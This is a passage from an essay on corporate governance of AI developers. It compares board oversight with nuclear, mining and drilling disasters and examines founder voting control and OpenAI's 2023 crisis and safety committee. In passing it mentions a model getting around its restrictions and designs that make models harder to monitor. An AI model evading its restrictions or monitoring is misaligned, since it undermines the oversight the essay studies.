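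Whistleblower law would probably not protect an employee who took such concerns to an outside evaluator. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who report to private third parties or the press. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He was speaking generally and had no firm opinion on these dismissals.

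The law therefore treats a report to the board very differently from a report to METR. But even a report to the board may be unprotected. A researcher who thinks a new design will make future models harder to monitor may not be reporting a breach of the law, or a danger serious enough to count under SB 53. The company can invite such warnings, but employees have to trust that the invitation is sincere.

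### Secrecy in nuclear power and weapons

Since the 1940s, the nuclear industry has faced the same conflict between keeping secrets and preventing disasters that AI companies face now.

At Chernobyl in 1986, pressing the emergency shutdown button probably triggered or worsened the power surge that destroyed the reactor. The reactor was already unstable, with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. The button sent the rods back into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, but the graphite sections attached to them first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

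Soviet engineers had known of this effect for more than two years. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, records that they found it in 1983 while testing a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation wrote to the other plants promising design changes but did not make them, and the precautions it recommended did not get into the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Chernobyl's staff also did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad.

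INSAG-7 blames poor communication between organisations, which is a broader fault than secrecy, and the letter about the rods shows that the designers did not hide everything. But the historian Serhii Plokhy and others trace much of the poor communication to the habits of the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons. That ministry ran the Leningrad plant, while a different one ran Chernobyl. Secrecy also misled outsiders after the accident. In 1986 the Soviet delegation told the agency that the operators were mostly to blame, and the agency's advisers largely accepted this until they learned more about the reactor's design.

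At Chernobyl, senior designers knew more than the people at the controls, the reverse of Texas City. The case is therefore strong evidence about how information flows between teams but weak evidence about boards. An AI developer could repeat the failure if one group discovered how a model gets around its restrictions and never told the group that runs the model.

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years, grade it, and give the results to the company's chief executive in confidence. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned, in front of their peers, how their plants compared. The companies' jointly owned insurer also considers the grades. The public doesn't see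 the inspection reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold incident reports that the institute had shared with it.

Confidentiality makes plant staff more willing to talk to inspectors, many of whom come from other plants. It also means a board may depend on its chief executive to find out how badly an inspection went. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the regulator had to shut it down in 1987 after finding operators sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a severe assessment of the company's management, and the president and chairman both left in 1988. A similar institute for AI would do better to send its reports to directors as well.

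Peer inspection might also be harder to organise among AI developers. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended a body like the nuclear industry's for offshore drilling, but noted that nuclear utilities had competed less than oil companies and so had fewer secrets to protect. AI developers compete even more fiercely, and an inspector from a rival laboratory would learn valuable information just by reading a training log.

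The closest precedent for directors may be the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a government agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988, after the Department of Energy and its predecessors had largely supervised themselves in secret for decades. It has up to five members with nuclear expertise and roughly 100 staff, some of whom work permanently at the sites. Members and staff can read classified information. The board can't order a site to stop work, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject its recommendations, normally in public. The board also publishes regular reports from its inspectors, with classified information removed.

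If inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can report publicly on safety at a plant that assembles nuclear warheads, then secrecy alone can't explain why an AI developer's directors would be uninformed. But the arrangement is fragile. In 2018 the Department of Energy, which the board oversees, issued an order limiting which facilities the board could oversee and which documents and meetings its staff could access. The board objected that this would stop it doing its job, and in December 2019, about a year and a half after the order, Congress changed the law to guarantee it "prompt and unfettered access".

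### What cleared directors and their own staff would add

No public evidence shows that security rules have kept information about risk from the board of an AI developer. In most of the available examples, the information reached directors. OpenAI's committee saw the o1 results and will receive Transluce's full findings. According to AsiaOne, employees also took their complaints about lax security to the board, and some thought afterwards that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, which would be a problem with the response to warnings rather than with secrecy.

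Still, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the same rules that could hide a project from directors would also hide it from outsiders. Board minutes are private, as are the redacted parts of Anthropic's risk report.

Government secrecy is a more definite barrier. Since 2024, specialists from the US nuclear weapons agency have tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified environment to see whether they reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. A director without a security clearance can't lawfully read the classified details. American defence contractors have dealt with this for decades. Certain senior people, usually including the chairman, must hold a clearance, and the company can formally exclude the other directors from classified information, even about the company's own work.

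A director with a security clearance could read classified test results and intelligence about attempts to steal a model. OpenAI's safety committee had a suitable member for this in 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. But a clearance only allows executives to show a director classified documents, and doesn't oblige them to mention that the documents exist. It also covers only government secrets, and most of an AI developer's secrets belong to the company. For company secrets, a board could give its safety committee the right to see everything and require executives to list the projects they have restricted.

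Having their own staff would probably help the directors more. A part-time director can't read thousands of test transcripts and may not be free to ask an outside expert about a secret project. Two or three specialists who worked only for the committee could read the transcripts and explain what they meant. They would need permanent access to restricted projects, the power to talk privately to the researchers, and the kind of protection from the chief executive that Caputo recommends for OpenAI's safety groups. OpenAI's outside assessors will do some of this, but Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and OpenAI chooses how much it can examine.

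Security staff could fairly object that such people would be ideal targets for a spy, because they would know about every restricted project. The committee could reduce this risk by having them read sensitive material only on the company's premises, giving them no access to the weights, and recording everything they open. It should also record every request that the company refuses or delays, so that directors can see where they were not allowed to look. Such a record would have been useful to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 2018.

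## Whether an informed board can act against a founder or chief executive

Directors who have seen all the evidence may still have to overrule the person who runs the company. Industrial boards could usually do this. Three months after the Macondo blowout, BP's board announced that its chief executive, Tony Hayward, would leave, and he had no block of votes to use against the decision. At some AI developers, a founder can replace the directors. If this were true of all AI developers, the power view would be largely right, and better reporting to boards would achieve little.

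The arrangements vary considerably between developers, however. When OpenAI's directors lost a dispute with their chief executive in 2023, shareholders' votes played almost no part.

### Who holds the votes

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and in most American companies whoever holds a majority of the votes can also remove them. Founders can keep that majority while owning little of the company if their shares carry extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction x of the company has 10x/(1 + 9x) of the votes, which is more than half once x exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

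Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns roughly 13 per cent of the company but has about 61 per cent of the votes, according to Meta's recent proxy statements. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then use his majority to remove them from the board.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes. Alphabet's board could dismiss its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, as long as Page and Brin didn't object.

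SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that Elon Musk held about 42 per cent of its equity and 79 per cent of its votes. The shares it issued for xAI will have changed these figures, but he almost certainly still has a majority of the votes.

Investors have done little to discourage dual-class shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

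### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October so that the company could sell shares to the public, describes a more complicated arrangement. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

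The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 10 per cent of the company on Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, but this would not reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't direct the founders' vote alone. He and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven founders and need two more for a majority. If the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose their vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining.

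On paper, the directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not use their special share to remove those directors. In this respect Anthropic is more like BP than Meta, although the trust's majority is less secure than it looks.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats before the listing, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of them the Amodeis. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own job, but not in a vote on whether to delay a model. The vacancy therefore gave him the casting vote on most questions. The listing documents promise the trust a majority of the authorised seats, but vacancies could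 still leave it without a majority of the sitting directors.

Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominations and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for this work, but exempt companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, which is meant to restrain the company's managers but has also allowed one of them to join the committee.

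Others can override the trust as well. Before the filing, Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that under the new structure the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Requiring the employees' support makes the override harder to use than if the founders could act alone, but OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with their chief executive in 2023.

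The trust also acts slowly. It has no authority over daily management or strategy and acts mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If trustees learned that Anthropic meant to release a dangerous model within days, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not stop the release themselves. They do have some rights to information, including notice before Anthropic takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

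It is uncertain whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among their areas of expertise, but Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for general good governance, not AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of the six built a reputation in AI research, though Narasimhan knows an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them, which may be nearly as useful as a background in AI research.

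Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust or its directors opposed the founders on a question of safety. They may have had no reason to, but their power to do so is untested. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Sam Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023. A non-profit board of six, including him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, controlled the company and could dismiss Altman by majority vote.

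Several of the other directors had come to believe that Altman was keeping information from them. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had more than once given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

The journalist Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor, just after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned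 it.

At BP, warnings weakened as they passed through several levels of managers to the directors. Toner and Hagey describe a failure at the last step, between the chief executive and the board. Neither describes a disaster that the missing information would have prevented, but directors who can't rely on what they are told about safety approvals have lost one of their main ways of overseeing the company.

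Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, defended Altman in *The Economist*, writing that they had found him highly forthcoming. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This contradicts Toner less than it seems to, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

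In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying. He testified in 2025 that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he sent the memo as a disappearing message because he feared it would leak. On 17 November 2023, he and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the staff and the public almost no details.

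Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how Altman's dismissal was reversed. Within a day, investors and employees were pressing for his return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed the letter. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the board.

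The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left. The directors could legally have refused to back down, but the company might then have lost nearly all its staff.

The directors also weakened their position by acting in secret. They did so to prevent Altman from organising against them, but it left nobody outside the boardroom ready to support them. Their evidence came partly from executives who did not want to be identified, so they could not easily publish it. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless they documented their reasons. Nobody can know whether a fuller explanation would have changed many employees' minds. But a board that may have to act against a popular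 chief executive needs evidence it can show to staff, and confidential warnings often don't provide it.

Dismissing Altman was also the most drastic step available. Delaying a model by a month would have threatened few people's jobs or shares, and hardly anyone would have resigned over it. A board may therefore be able to delay a model's release even when it couldn't survive an attempt to remove the person who wants it released.

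### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee could delay a major release until it was satisfied that safety concerns had been resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*.

A restructuring in October 2025 kept this power but moved it. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. California and Delaware let the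 restructuring go ahead in return for these terms.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is still Zico Kolter's testimony at the trial between Elon Musk and Altman in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models many other times.

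Kolter's committee has therefore done more than Pike River's, which had not met for 13 months when the mine exploded. But his evidence doesn't show that the committee could stop a release that Altman badly wanted. If nobody resisted the delays, they were probably short or did OpenAI little harm, or the executives agreed with them. OpenAI has not identified the models it delayed or said how long it held them back.

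The extent of the committee's authority is also unclear. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of that phrase. The right could cover a decision to restart a hacking test, or only the release of a finished model. If it covers only releases, the tests behind the Hugging Face incident were outside the committee's authority.

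Most of the people who would have to defend the committee's decisions also sit on the board of the company it oversees. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors of the Foundation, nine of whom are also directors of the corporation. The Foundation can remove the corporation's directors, but these nine would hold most of the votes on their own removal. The other two would need four of them to reach a majority.

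Several directors have business interests that depend on OpenAI. According to the Report Card, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with it. He, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Report Card was written by people campaigning against OpenAI, and none of this proves that a director has put private interests first. But these people would lose money or business if OpenAI did badly, which a long delay to an important model might cause.

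The committee's part-time members apparently still have no staff of their own. Under an agreement that is not public, the corporation must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the people and resources it reasonably needs. By September 2026 the Foundation had still not appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization". If that is his view, he may not think the committee needs its own staff.

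On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He and Kolter are the only directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. Christiano can observe the corporation's meetings but cannot vote. In his government job, he will stand aside from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

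The agreement with the states required a second director of this kind by late October, and the Report Card suspects that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity after a summer of bad news. Either way, the committee gained a member who can read a technical report himself and has long believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, whereas BP's board got only an adviser of this sort after Texas City.

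Nothing published since the summer shows whether anyone told the committee about the early signs in May and June. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October letter to the committee but did not discuss what it had known. In September, California's attorney general announced an investigation of the incident, and that investigation might eventually make the committee's papers public.

### Massey Energy and OceanGate

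Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, an American coal company. He was not its founder and owned very little of it, so its directors could have dismissed him at any meeting.

Massey Energy's directors had plenty of warning about how Don Blankenship, the chief executive, ran the company. In a 2005 memo that became notorious, he told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything other than "run coal". The hedge fund manager Daniel Loeb and an ally won seats on the board in 2006 but resigned the next year, complaining of poor risk management and Massey's confrontational attitude to regulators. In 2008 the company settled a shareholder lawsuit by promising closer board oversight of safety. In 2009 federal inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders, which were public, at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia.

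On 5 April 2010 methane ignited in the mine and set off a much larger explosion of coal dust, killing 29 men. Federal investigators later found that mine officials had recorded hazards in an internal book and left them out of the official one. The directors kept Blankenship until he retired at the end of the year. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he spent a year in prison.

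Massey's directors knew far more than Pike River's did, although the second book would have deceived them as well as the inspectors. They had the votes to act against Blankenship but seem to have deferred to him because he had dominated the company for nearly two decades. His power resembled Altman's in 2023 more than Zuckerberg's, since it depended on other people believing that the company needed him.

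OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, had a dominant founder, Stockton Rush. He was its chief executive, sat on its board and often piloted its submersible, *Titan*. On 18 June 2023 *Titan*'s carbon-fibre hull collapsed during a dive, killing Rush and the four others on board.

The US Coast Guard's 2025 report concluded that the loss of OceanGate's submersible *Titan* was preventable. The company had dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he wrote a report on the submersible's faults. Managers used the threat of dismissal to discourage other staff from raising concerns. In July 2022 people aboard *Titan* heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and readings from the hull sensors changed afterwards, but the company did not investigate properly and kept diving. The investigators found that neither the board nor anyone else had effectively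 checked the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Having the most to lose does not necessarily make a founder careful. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, risked his own life in the Titan submersible, yet he didn't listen to David Lochridge's warnings about its hull.

Some high-hazard companies have had dominant leaders, but this is not typical. BP, Pike River Coal and TEPCO all missed or discounted warnings without one. Founders' control in AI is unusual in its scale and permanence. OceanGate was a small company with one vessel that could reach the *Titanic*, while Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are among the largest companies in the world. Massey's directors had the power to act and needed only to decide to use it, but Meta's directors can't outvote Zuckerberg.

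Founder control can also help safety. A founder who is worried about a model can hold it back even if shareholders object. Anthropic defends its founders' votes partly on the grounds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true of the present founders. But a founder's judgement depends on what people are willing to tell the founder, and employees may hesitate to bring bad news to someone nobody can dismiss.

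The value of better reporting depends heavily on whether the board can act. Suppose a direct channel to the board raises the chance that a warning reaches directors from 24 to 77 per cent, as in the earlier illustration of Pike River's filters. If directors who hear a warning can stop the danger 90 per cent of the time, the channel raises the chance of stopping it from about 22 to 69 per cent. If a founder overrules them so often that they succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the channel raises that chance from about 5 to 15 per cent.

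A channel that brings warnings to the board is still worth having when the directors cannot overrule a founder, partly because good evidence may persuade the founder. But giving directors more power does little if the warnings never reach them, so reformers who concentrate only on voting rights or only on reporting will probably be disappointed.

### What the law can do

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's public benefit corporation, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to find out about the company's central risks. The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, gave people listeria, and three of them died. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

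Blue Bell made only ice cream, so contamination was its most important risk. Yet according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria for years, and the minutes did not show that they had told the directors. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote the opinion, which held that occasional reports on operations were not enough. The defendants settled, reportedly for $60 million.

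The court also considered the Kruse family's influence over the board. The family had run Blue Bell for decades, and one member was chairman and chief executive. The shareholder could sue only if at least eight of the 15 directors were too close to the defendants to decide the matter fairly, and the lower court had counted seven. Strine added an eighth director, who owed his career to the family.

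Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes how the duty might apply to companies whose AI systems improve themselves. Directors can be liable if they never set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings. A judge applied this reasoning to Boeing's directors in 2021. Executives have a similar duty within their own areas, including a duty to pass serious warnings up to the board. No court has yet decided whether control of an AI system is a central risk. But a court has treated listeria as a central risk for an ice cream company, so it would be strange to treat loss of control as peripheral to Anthropic.

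This standard is hard to meet, however, because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Delaware courts dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into government networks, because the complaint did not show bad faith.

The duty is mostly about information, so it fits Pike River better than Massey. It can require a board to set up a safety committee, demand reports and record its discussions of them. A board that does all this and then approves a risky release has usually met its obligations, because courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision that breaks no law. Shareholders also sue to recover the company's losses, so even widespread harm to the public from a model would count only as far as it cost the company money.

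The duty gives outside directors some leverage over a controlling founder. They can tell the founder that they need full safety reports to avoid personal liability, and the company can't waive liability for bad faith as it can for carelessness. The founder is usually a director too, and can also be sued. But such a lawsuit doesn't take away the founder's votes, and it normally comes after the harm.

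Meta shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors for about $8 billion, accusing them of failing to make the company obey a 2012 privacy order. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, before Zuckerberg had testified. The defendants later agreed to a $190 million payment to the company. Zuckerberg remained chairman and chief executive and kept the same control over who sat on the board.

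A sale can end such a case. Strine, who was also the judge in a lawsuit over Upper Big Branch, thought in 2011 that shareholders had a plausible claim against Massey's directors. But he declined to block Massey's sale to a rival, and when it went through, shareholders lost the right to sue on the company's behalf.

Companies can also leave Delaware, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved its legal home to Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 per cent threshold would be $30 billion of shares.
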